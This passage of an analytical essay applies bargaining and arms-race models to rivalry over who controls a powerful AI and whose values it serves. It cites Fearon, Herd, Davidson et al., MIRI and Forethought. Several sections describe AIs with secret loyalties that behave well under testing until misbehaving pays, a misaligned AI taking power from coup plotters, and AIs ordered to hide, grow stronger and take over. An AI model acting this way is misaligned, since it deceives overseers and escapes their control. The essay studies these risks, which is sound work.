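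Much of the work on extrapolating a single adult's values can go ahead without deciding on the base. But agreeing on the base probably gets harder as that work succeeds. The two physicists could agree on a method because neither knew what it would find. People are in a similar position now, because nobody can say which base would favour them. Ana, Ben and Cy could agree today to count each other equally and reconsider the herons later. But once the AI has worked out who wins under each arrangement, Ben will know that counting a single unborn farmer is enough to get him his farmland.

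## Whether rivals could reach and keep an agreement

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy settle every question so far. They agree that the AI should count each of them equally and put their values on the zero-one scale, and all three can see that this is fair. The AI reports that boats win. But Ben still owns the pumps, and he values farmland at 1 and boats at 0.2. He may prefer a decent chance of draining the lake to accepting a result he agrees is fair.

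### A deal that both sides should prefer

Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such fights are puzzling. Fighting harms both sides, so two states that reach a settlement after a war would both have been better off reaching the same settlement without one. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the states didn't find a deal they both preferred, as well as what each hoped to gain by fighting.

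Suppose a developer is close to having a very powerful AI, and a group of governments wants a say in what it does. If they fight, the winner gets complete control of the AI. The developer has a 60% chance of winning, and the fight does each side damage equal to 10% of the value of complete control. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of that value to the developer and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the governments. Both would therefore do better under any agreement that gives the developer between 50% and 70% of the value and the governments the rest.

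In Fearon's notation, side A wins with probability *p*, the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*A and *c*B, and the range of deals runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, so higher costs widen the range. The result assumes that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over.

This doesn't make the deal fair. If the AI counted all living humans equally, a developer with 8,000 employees would have about a millionth of the total weight, far below 50%. The employees would accept this only if they valued a world run on everybody's wishes at least half as highly as one run on their own. Some of them surely would. But if the employees don't, the developer will hold out for a different procedure even if everyone knows which one is fair.

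Fearon is skeptical that rivals fight because the thing they want can't be divided, since they can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. If control of an AI couldn't be divided, a lottery that gave the developer control with 60% probability would be worth 0.6 to the developer and 0.4 to the governments, and both would prefer that to fighting. But if the developer lost the draw, it might refuse to hand over the AI. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, where a deal fails because a party will later have the power and the motive to break it.

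### A promise that the developer can't make

The developer's power may also be growing. Suppose control of the AI is worth 1 per year and both sides value each year at 90% of the year before it, so permanent control is worth 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins, which is still 10% of the value of permanent control. The winner keeps control for good. The developer has a 60% chance of winning this year, but its AI will improve, raising that chance to 90% from next year.

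If the governments fight now, they can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If they wait, fighting next year will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The developer could then give them nothing from that point on, and they would have no reason to fight. The most the developer can offer them now is complete control for this year, which is worth 1. That is less than the 3 they expect from fighting, so they fight now.

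A permanent split could have left both sides better off than fighting. A 40% share would be worth 4 to the governments, and the remaining 60% would be worth 6 to the developer, which can expect only 5 from fighting now. But nobody can make the developer keep to that split next year.

With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the developer's chances of winning this year and afterwards, *δ* for the 90%, and *c*B for the governments' cost of fighting, Fearon's condition for a fight is

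*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − *δ*)²

In the example, this is 0.21 > 0.01. A rise in the developer's chance of winning from 60% to about 68% would be enough. But the speed of the change matters a great deal. If that chance rose by only one percentage point a year, the developer could keep the peace by making a concession each year.

Neither side misunderstands the other in this model. The governments fight because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, not because they expect an attack. Fearon thinks such fears made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and it could not credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans.

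An AI that knew everyone's values perfectly would not remove the problem just by telling each side what the other wants. It might help by showing that the developer's leaders care about keeping promises for its own sake, but the governments would have to trust the AI's reading of them and trust that the same leaders would still be in charge next year.

A small concession can create the same difficulty if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both governments had wanted to avoid. Letting a developer keep its AI "for research only" could be a concession of this kind if the research produces a stronger successor.

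One remedy is for the rising side to give away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. To avoid a fight this year, a developer could similarly put part of its computing power under the governments' control, so that its chance of winning stays near 60% next year instead of rising.

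### Bluffing, and checking what an AI is for

Even when neither side's power is changing, the two sides may disagree about which is stronger. If the developer believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 70% of the prize. If the governments think their chance is 60%, they will insist on at least 50%. These demands add up to 120%, so no division satisfies both.

Rivals could tell each other how strong they are, but each side gets a better deal if the other thinks it is strong, so neither can simply believe what it hears. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's army. Japan could not correct this by announcing that its forces were good, and revealing how it planned to win might have made it less likely to win. A developer with an impressive unreleased model has a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration may show rivals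 how to copy the model or defend against it.

Fearon suspected that limits on people's reasoning might explain more of these disagreements than secret information does. If secret information were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimates of their chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which they had.

The governments would also have to check the AI itself. Suppose the developer has promised to build one that counts everybody equally. Inspectors could read the written instructions, but training might have given the AI another goal, by accident or because somebody at the company wanted it to be secretly loyal. They could test its behavior, but an AI with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly until it could gain something by misbehaving. Even if they approved it, the company could retrain it after they left. A commenter under Herd's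 *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) makes this last point about openly available models, which people can easily turn from systems with good values into systems that just follow orders.

Tools that reveal an AI's real goals could also solve part of the political problem. In Fearon's account, states break agreements because no authority can enforce them. An AI that both sides had inspected, and that neither could retrain alone, could enforce one. Once it was running, the developer might be unable to break the deal even if it wanted to. The dangerous period would be before then, when the developer is getting stronger and the AI meant to restrain it doesn't exist yet.

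### A race between developers

Rivalry over control can also make people build an AI less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

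A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all of them choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds the same tiny amount to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain and the loss are equal:

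*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*). It falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more to who wins and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Knowing how capable teams are increases the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the runner-up. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by abandoning all precautions. The most capable team wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

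The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 3:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *µ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the probability of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

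These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of *µ* and the model leaves out a good deal. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, suggests that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work in the real world, so developers would take some precautions out of self-interest. That is probably true for faults that customers notice every day, but it is less reassuring about a fault that appears only once the AI is powerful enough to do something irreversible.

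If a one-person solution were cheap and quick to apply, no team would gain by skipping it, and the accidents in the model would largely disappear. If it took an extra six months, it would be the kind of precaution that a team under pressure skips. How much pressure the teams feel depends on what each expects the others to do with their AI. If they all plan to serve only their owners, each has good reason to fear losing. If each could prove that its AI would serve everybody, *e* would be close to 0 and no team would lose much by being careful. An agreement about whose values to use would also make a technical failure less likely.

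The model also implies that inspectors who publish how far ahead each team is might push the leader into taking more risks. It would be safer for them to report only on each team's precautions and what its AI is trained to pursue.

### Power that needs fewer people

Ben can't farm the whole lakebed alone. He needs people to run the pumps and drive the tractors, and they might refuse. Rulers have the same problem on a larger scale, because soldiers can disobey and officials can resign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. They worry about AI workforces that are loyal to a single leader, about secret loyalties, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable systems.

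A one-person solution makes such a coup easier, because an AI that can faithfully serve anyone can serve someone who wants to take over. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues more generally that any method for pointing an AI at universal flourishing could also point it at anything else. If the method works, some person or group will have to decide where to point it.

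Using an AI to seize power would be very risky for the plotters today. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned AI could take the power for itself. This risk should deter sensible plotters, but learning to align an AI with one person's values would remove it.

A better objection is that developers don't have to build perfectly obedient AIs. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AIs refuse to help with coups, that developers have them audited for secret loyalties, and that several parties get access to advanced systems. A company could do all this without deciding whose values are best. But an AI that refuses its owner's orders for other people's sake no longer serves just one person, and somebody has to decide when it should refuse.

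Herd worries more about many people having obedient AIs than about one person having one. He expects the first AIs with general human-level abilities to follow orders, because obedient AIs seem easier to build and because people who run AI projects like power. He doubts that whoever has the first one will stop everyone else from building theirs, since that would take sabotage and elaborate monitoring, might escalate to a nuclear war, and would require more courage than most people have. He therefore expects AIs that can improve themselves to spread, until one owner tells theirs to hide, get stronger and take over before somebody else's does. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once, with more and more players.

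In Fearon's framework, the outcome depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose the developer has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first, but only 40% if the governments do. If each side would still lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, the developer needs at least 70% of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the governments need at least 50%. No division gives both enough, although both would still prefer many divisions to a war. Repeating the game doesn't help if the loser of the first round is permanently eliminated. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this large in practice and mostly make other causes of war worse.

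Several commenters on Herd's post also doubt that attackers would have such an advantage. One thinks biotechnology comes close to giving them one, but sees no reason to assume the same of every other field. Another thinks the argument contradicts itself, because an AI strong enough to win by striking first should also be strong enough to stop rivals from building more. The reply is that such an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so people may put it off until it is even bloodier. A third commenter points out that all the owners would have superhuman advisers, who would warn them if they were heading for disaster and could cooperate instead. Those warnings would greatly reduce miscalculation and overconfidence, but they would help less if nobody could enforce an agreement, because the honest advice might then be to strike first.

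Herd mentions the nuclear standoff as a partial counterexample, since people have survived it so far, though it has only nine participants. A commenter replies that more participants might even strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor. After the discussion, Herd thought that a handful of very powerful AIs under a few governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a moratorium on building more, and share the benefits widely enough to get other governments to join. His scenario depends heavily on attackers having the advantage, which nobody has established, but his critics also haven't shown that giving every owner a perfectly faithful AI would be safe.

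### What rivals had agreed by October 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

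Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that its rivals have no particular reason to trust.

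These measures are meant to give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", in words quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The reported terms deal with whether companies can control their systems, but they don't address whose intentions or values the systems should serve. An AI that faithfully served only its maker could pass all these checks, as long as it didn't hack anyone or help to build weapons.

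At the same event, Trump described competition with China in terms close to the race model with maximum enmity. He said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

Companies or countries that can't read a rule can't tell whether a competitor is following it, so they have less reason to restrain themselves. In early August, for example, officials and leading AI companies met at the White House to clear up confusion over the regulation of the most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government kept the resulting rules private.

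### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The accord is a thin agreement, but rivals have made better ones before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. Missiles are easier to count than germ cultures, and an AI's goals are probably harder to inspect than either. Large data centers are much easier to find, so an agreement to limit each side's computing power looks closer to the missile treaty than an agreement on what an AI should value does.

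Some arms control has worked by keeping both sides vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could expect to attack and escape retaliation. In the developer example, a similar arrangement would leave the governments able to shut down the developer's data centers however good its AI became. The developer's chance of winning would then stay near 60%, so it would have no reason to break a deal that gave it 60% of the prize. But a party can withdraw from such an arrangement, as the United States did from the missile defense treaty in 2002. An AI may also eventually be able to protect its own data centers.

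Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, gives another reason not to treat commitment problems as hopeless. Many long conflicts ended in negotiated settlements even though the parties had good reason to distrust each other. Commitment problems do explain why the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Hitler, whose promises they thought worthless.

*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends a narrower agreement between governments. It argues that nobody can currently give a superintelligent AI any particular goal, so the first one would kill everyone regardless of who built it. People who disagree about religion and politics can still agree to prevent that. The page therefore advises world leaders to negotiate a halt first and leave out the question of whose values to use, because arguing over who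 gets to choose the AI's values encourages people to race to build it. If the question comes up, the page gives the same answer as Arbital, which is to extrapolate what all living humans would want.

This is good advice if its premise is right, since a machine that kills its owner is not worth fighting over. But a one-person solution would make the premise false, because the winner would get a prize. Governments that had agreed only on avoiding extinction would have no agreement about who receives it. Defenders of the website's advice would answer that an early quarrel over values could wreck the halt, and that without the halt nobody would survive to benefit from the prize.

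There is still a good case for agreeing early on at least the outline of a division. Suppose two developers are equally likely to take the lead, and the leader will be able to take everything. Each can expect half the prize on average, so neither loses anything by promising to share equally, and both avoid the losses from fighting. Once one of them knows that it has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a conflict, after subtracting 0.1 for those losses, and will refuse an equal split. Not knowing who is ahead therefore makes a fair agreement easier to reach. It also makes the race less dangerous, since the race model's risks are lowest when no team knows its position.

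An early promise must still hold after one developer pulls ahead. If the promise is only a signed statement that everyone's values will count, the leader could break it and suffer only embarrassment. The developers would do better to give up some control while they are still equal, for instance by placing their largest data centers under joint management and letting inspectors approve each new AI's goals before it runs. Each has a selfish reason to accept this, because neither yet knows whether it will be the one that falls behind and needs protection.

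## How large the political part is beside the rest

Developers who place their data centers under joint management give up something valuable, and they have little reason to do so unless much depends on whose values an AI serves. Some of the people who have worked on alignment longest think the choice of values is a minor part of the task. They don't all mean the same thing by this, and some of what they say suggests the choice is not minor.

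### The list from 2004

Yudkowsky opened the paper that proposed CEV with a list of what a safe AI project has to do:

1. Keep a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites its own code.
2. Choose something nice to do with the AI.
3. Find a kind of goal that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species.

He called avoiding extinction the hard part. An AI that exists to get its reward button pressed may fill the solar system with ever-larger records of reward, and one trained to make people smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. He thought keeping a goal fixed was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing nice values was about midway in difficulty between these two technical problems.

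He also thought people spend so much time arguing about it because it is the easiest part to explain, just as anyone can say why they want to fly to London without the engineering knowledge to explain how a Boeing 747 works.

He still thought the choice was important. He wrote that a project can fail as easily at the end as at the beginning, and that few fail at the end only because few get that far. Many would-be revolutionaries sit in cafes writing constitutions and never take power, but most of those who do take power go on to wreak havoc. He also imagined a careless team that somehow solved every technical problem. Its AI might take away everyone's liberty in order to protect them from pain and distress.

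Yudkowsky's list doesn't include getting people to accept the choice. Choosing something nice is a normative problem, and he was ranking problems by how difficult they are in theory. A political problem can be simple in theory and still go unsolved, as when two countries know roughly what a peace settlement would look like but don't sign one for decades. He does address politics elsewhere in the paper, where one of his aims for CEV is to give living people no motive to fight over the AI's starting design. That makes politics a constraint on the design, but how hard it would be to satisfy remains open.

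### Pointing an AI at anything

Nate Soares put the case more strongly in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023). (Yudkowsky wrote the 2004 paper for the same institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under an earlier name.) Soares thinks most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and comparatively little of it is picking the goal.

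He expects the first powerful AIs to be made of makeshift parts that pull in different directions, with no single place where engineers could put the right goal. What such an AI ends up pursuing would depend on how it resolves these conflicts as it reflects on itself, much as Ana's opinion of the lake depended on which books she read first. In time it might settle on a single goal, but by then it would be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing it.

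His test case is an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe, a goal that involves no dispute about whose values to use. He complains that people respond with training methods that might produce an AI that cares a little about diamonds in some contexts, not an AI that reliably pursues them.

Soares says at the start that he is clarifying this view, not arguing for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post was less sure of the outcome, and saw no strong reason to expect that an AI would or wouldn't end up pursuing a goal that most of its makeshift parts favor. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a similar position. It offers more hope than Yudkowsky and Soares do that AIs with strange motives would refrain from seizing power, but calls relying on this extremely dangerous. Such doubts make the technical problem urgent, but they don't justify near-certainty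 of a bad outcome.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks for far less than an AI that serves anybody's considered values. He would accept a powerful AI that did one important job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and he thinks practically all the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty.

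By that standard, an AI would count as aligned if it made Ana the permanent ruler of the Earth, or if it kept a few thousand people alive in a zoo. Someone who says that values are a small matter beside alignment in this sense hasn't counted the work of extrapolating Ana's values as part of either values or alignment. That work is also at least partly technical, and nobody knows how much of it there is.

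He also explains why he expects the technical work to fail. He thinks people would solve the technical problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they won't get retries because the first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI kills everyone. This reasoning partly applies to the choice of values. If an AI puts an unfair choice into effect permanently, people get only one try at that choice, although they would survive the mistake.

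### What "minor" can mean

Suppose a tank of chemicals is about to leak and poison the lake and all the land around it. Ana, Ben and Cy should deal with the tank first, because otherwise none of them will have a lake or a farm to argue over. Their argument may still be hard to settle, since an engineer might seal the tank in a week and the neighbours might then quarrel for thirty years. It also still matters to Ben, who could lose his farmland through the leak or through the outcome of the argument.

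People who call choosing values a minor part of alignment likewise confuse the claims that it is easier than the technical work, that it can wait, and that less depends on it. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Serving a household or a platoon

Geoffrey Miller used the phrase "central dogma" for the belief that it is easy to go from aligning AI with one person's values to aligning it with many people's. He set out his doubts at length in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). One of his examples is a domestic robot that works for a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and can't please all of them all the time.

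Another example is an AI that gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The platoon has a lieutenant and three or four squads, each with a sergeant and six to ten soldiers. A few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians are nearby. The Pentagon may have bought the AI to win battles with few avoidable casualties, but day to day it learns from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who have careers and families to think about.

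Miller argues that models of strategic behavior become complicated very quickly when people can form alliances and switch sides. The number of possible groups does grow quickly with the number of people. A family of five can form 31 different groups, counting each person alone as a group. A platoon of the size he describes, with 22 to 45 members, can form between about 4 million and 35 trillion, so an AI that had to predict every possible alliance would struggle.

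But it would have to do this only if it were predicting or managing a negotiation. A weighted sum for 45 soldiers has 45 terms, and a computer can add them up instantly. Miller's examples are better evidence that people have a lot to disagree about than that an answer is hard to compute. The four-step argument also compares the one-person task with what remains after somebody has completed it. Serving a family from scratch could be harder than serving one person even if most of the work is the same.

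Several people who replied to Miller pointed to aims that nearly everyone shares. One said that someone dying of cancer should of course be saved, and another said that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller answered that people can't even agree to spend much public money on research into extending life, because many think death is natural and good. He added that some groups advocate human extinction. But he granted that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, and assault worse than theft.

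A few advocates of extinction are a problem for any approach that needs unanimity, but much less of a problem for CEV, which doesn't. Miller's critics have the stronger argument about preventing catastrophe. But nearly all the aims in their replies are about preventing catastrophe, and agreeing on those doesn't settle what else to do, just as neighbours who agree that nobody should poison the lake may still disagree about whether to drain it.

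A different reply proposed that an AI follow the orders of the relevant human authority, within the limits of existing human rights law. This would settle much of the platoon example, since armies already have rules about who gives orders and how soldiers must treat civilians. Someone objected that governments enforce human rights law so weakly that an AI following it rigidly would cause enormous change. The countries that signed these treaties had agreed on the wording, but many relied on being able to ignore it.

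Of the remaining work, the mathematics of combining values looks much easier than what Soares describes, because economists have had usable rules for decades. The difficulty of the politics is harder to judge. One test is whether people could succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries. They have already had thousands of years to practice sharing power, and they still fight over it. But many countries have become fairly good at sharing it, and a political settlement can be tolerable without being perfect.

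### Agreements that have to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares make the clearest case for postponing the choice of values. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they call the question of whose values to use "thorny" but "moot" at present, and say it is a problem they would love to have. They compare a superintelligence to a suicide button, not a genie in a lamp. They advise against combining any other cause, including their own proposal, CEV, with the survival of humanity.

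The international ban they want first is a political task, so they postpone only the politics of values. If they are right, the political work of securing a ban comes before most of the technical work, since engineers will need the time it would give them.

Arbital's article describes CEV as too complicated for anyone's first superhuman AI. It proposes that the first one carry out a limited task, and that people turn to CEV after they have escaped the immediate danger. According to MIRI's essay, the task must be large enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. To give a rough idea of the power required, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate this. Any act on that scale would override companies and governments all over the world. A team that acted this way to postpone the question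 of whose wishes count would already be answering part of it.

Arbital also presents CEV as a plan that people could agree on in advance, with commitments and checks to ensure that whoever later controls the AI still follows it. People would have to make this agreement before the AI extrapolates their values.

Others expect trouble over who controls AI well before anyone solves alignment. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson divides people who worry about AI into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. The Orthodox worry almost entirely about AIs that deceive people while working to destroy them. Aaronson counts himself among the Reform branch, who worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AIs as weapons and expect this danger much sooner.

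They are probably right about the order, because misusing an AI requires much less than aligning it with one person's values. Ben needs an AI that can run the pumps and keep the council away from them. It doesn't have to know what he would want after ten years of reflection, and it could even be slightly unreliable.

There may also be very little time between solving the one-person problem and having to use the solution. Forethought is a research organization that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. Its *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the arrival of AGI as a moment when people might settle many other matters for good, such as a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. If people wait to discuss these questions until the engineers have finished, the AI's owners might already have answered them.

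### Survival and what follows it

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built a superintelligence without solving the technical problem. He thought the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because they would build one sooner and the outcome would be the same. If nobody can give an AI the values they intend, it makes no difference whether their values are good.

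Once people can do this, the choice matters, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI, and let *q* be how good the future is if it does, as a fraction of how good it could be. The expected value is *s* × *q*. Making survival certain would add *q*(1 − *s*), and making the future as good as possible would add *s*(1 − *q*). The gain from a better future is larger whenever *s* is greater than *q*.

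| | *s* | *q* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival likely, most value at risk | 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| Survival unlikely, most value at risk | 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Survival likely, most futures good | 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

The figures in the top row come from an illustration in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be, but he now puts it at 5% to 10%. His *Better Futures* (2025) presents work on improving the future as a complement to preventing extinction.

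Yudkowsky's pessimism about survival puts him near the middle row. Someone who would be almost satisfied if everybody lived a long and comfortable life belongs in the bottom row. So people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the choice of values matters, because they differ over how good a future has to be to count as a success.

The calculation is a limited guide to what to work on. It measures the most anyone could gain, but doesn't measure how easy that gain would be to get. *q* also depends on other things besides whose values an AI serves.

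### When there is plenty for everyone

The most hopeful reason to think little depends on the choice is that there may be enough for everyone. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* includes a personal version of this argument. The writer expects their own selfish desires to be satisfied almost immediately, which would leave nearly all of the universe for the welfare of other minds.

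Suppose Ana and Ben have 1,000,000 units of resources to divide, and each of them values *r* units at

*r*/(1 + *r*)

One unit is worth 0.5 to each of them, nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth more than 1. Getting half of the total for certain is worth 0.999998, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half of 0.999999, or about 0.5. Neither would take the gamble, and Ben would turn down a fight even if he had a 99.99% chance of winning.

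Now suppose each of them values resources in proportion to the amount, with the whole total worth 1. A guaranteed half is then worth 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of getting everything. If neither loses anything by fighting, Ben would prefer a fight to an equal split once he had a 51% chance of winning. If both lose something by fighting, as Fearon assumes, they would still prefer some division to a fight. But Ben would ask for a share that matched his strength, so proportional values threaten the equal split more than they threaten peace.

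Most people presumably have wants of both sorts. Suppose Ben values his resources at

*r*/(1 + *r*) + *r*/100,000

The left-hand part covers things like food, health and a pleasant home, which he soon has enough of. The right-hand part covers some ambition that can absorb any amount, and it is so weak that with 1,000 units he would hardly notice it. The chance of winning at which he starts to prefer a free gamble to a sure half is:

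| Total to divide | Value of a sure half | Value of everything | Chance of winning he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 1.003 | 1.009 | 99.4% |
| 1,000,000 units | 6 | 11 | 54.5% |

Abundance has made Ben more willing to gamble. As he gets richer, he satisfies his other wants and is left with the ambition that a fair share can't satisfy.

In the discussion of *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, one participant expects people who have aligned AIs to spend their wealth on their own consumption rather than on grand moral projects. Another replies that selfish desires will be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, so most resources will go to moral values that can always use more. If that reply is right, abundance will end conflict over consumption, but the people who control most of the universe will be those with the strongest reason to want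 more of it.

The argument from abundance is right that how heavily an AI weights each person matters much less when resources are plentiful. If Ben's wants are all of the kind that he can satisfy, 100 units are worth 0.99 to him and 200 units are worth 0.995, so he gains little from a scale that doubles his weight, and how to compare him with Ana hardly matters. But he would still lose everything if the AI left him out, so whether it counts each person at all matters just as much under abundance.

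### What people want once they are rich

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with great wealth to spend most of it on whatever they tire of most slowly. For many people that could be helping others, but somebody might instead want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies the way others collect coins. They might also want more and more shrines to themselves, or a larger work of art than their rival has.

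Giving by present-day billionaires suggests that people don't automatically become generous once they have more than they can use. Forethought's essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. However, someone who expects to stay in business may have reasons for keeping capital that would disappear in a world of plenty.

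Even generous people might want different things. Nearly everyone today agrees that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has them. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might choose unbroken bliss with hardly any wants, which the second would see as a waste of a life.

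Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres in any direction. They end up close together, but they might end up very far apart if they each walked a hundred miles. Yudkowsky hopes that, under CEV, growing up together would keep people on similar paths. Nobody has shown which picture better describes moral reflection.

People with different values can sometimes trade. If most people want an ordinary good life in the Milky Way, and a small group wants to fill the rest of the reachable universe with as much well-being as possible, each side can have almost everything it wants. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

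Trade does much less for groups that each want as much as possible of one particular thing. People who seem to have a lot in common can find it hardest to trade. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, so nothing they could build would satisfy both. Each could probably make a better bargain with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Some groups might also threaten to produce what others hate to extract concessions. Unlike spoilers, they needn't enjoy the harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that such threats could leave the future worse than nothing.

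The essay adds that the timing of a bargain matters, which fits Ben's changing attitude to gambling. If people bargained now, many would get most of what they want from a modest share, because their ordinary wants are still unsatisfied. Once they are very rich, only their unlimited wants are left, and those are harder to satisfy. So a bargain that everyone would find generous this decade could seem too small to them later.

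The idea that any human's values would do nearly as well as everyone's assumes that humans who reflected under good conditions would mostly come to agree with each other, while AIs with other goals would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill also question this assumption. They find it less plausible than two alternatives, one in which hardly anyone would converge with anyone else, and one in which some feature of the world would draw many humans, aliens and AIs toward the same view. If hardly anyone converges, an AI that faithfully served Ana could waste most of the universe by Ben's standards, though it would at least leave him alive. If nearly everyone converges, the choice between Ana and Ben matters little, but some failures to align the AI with either of them might also matter little.

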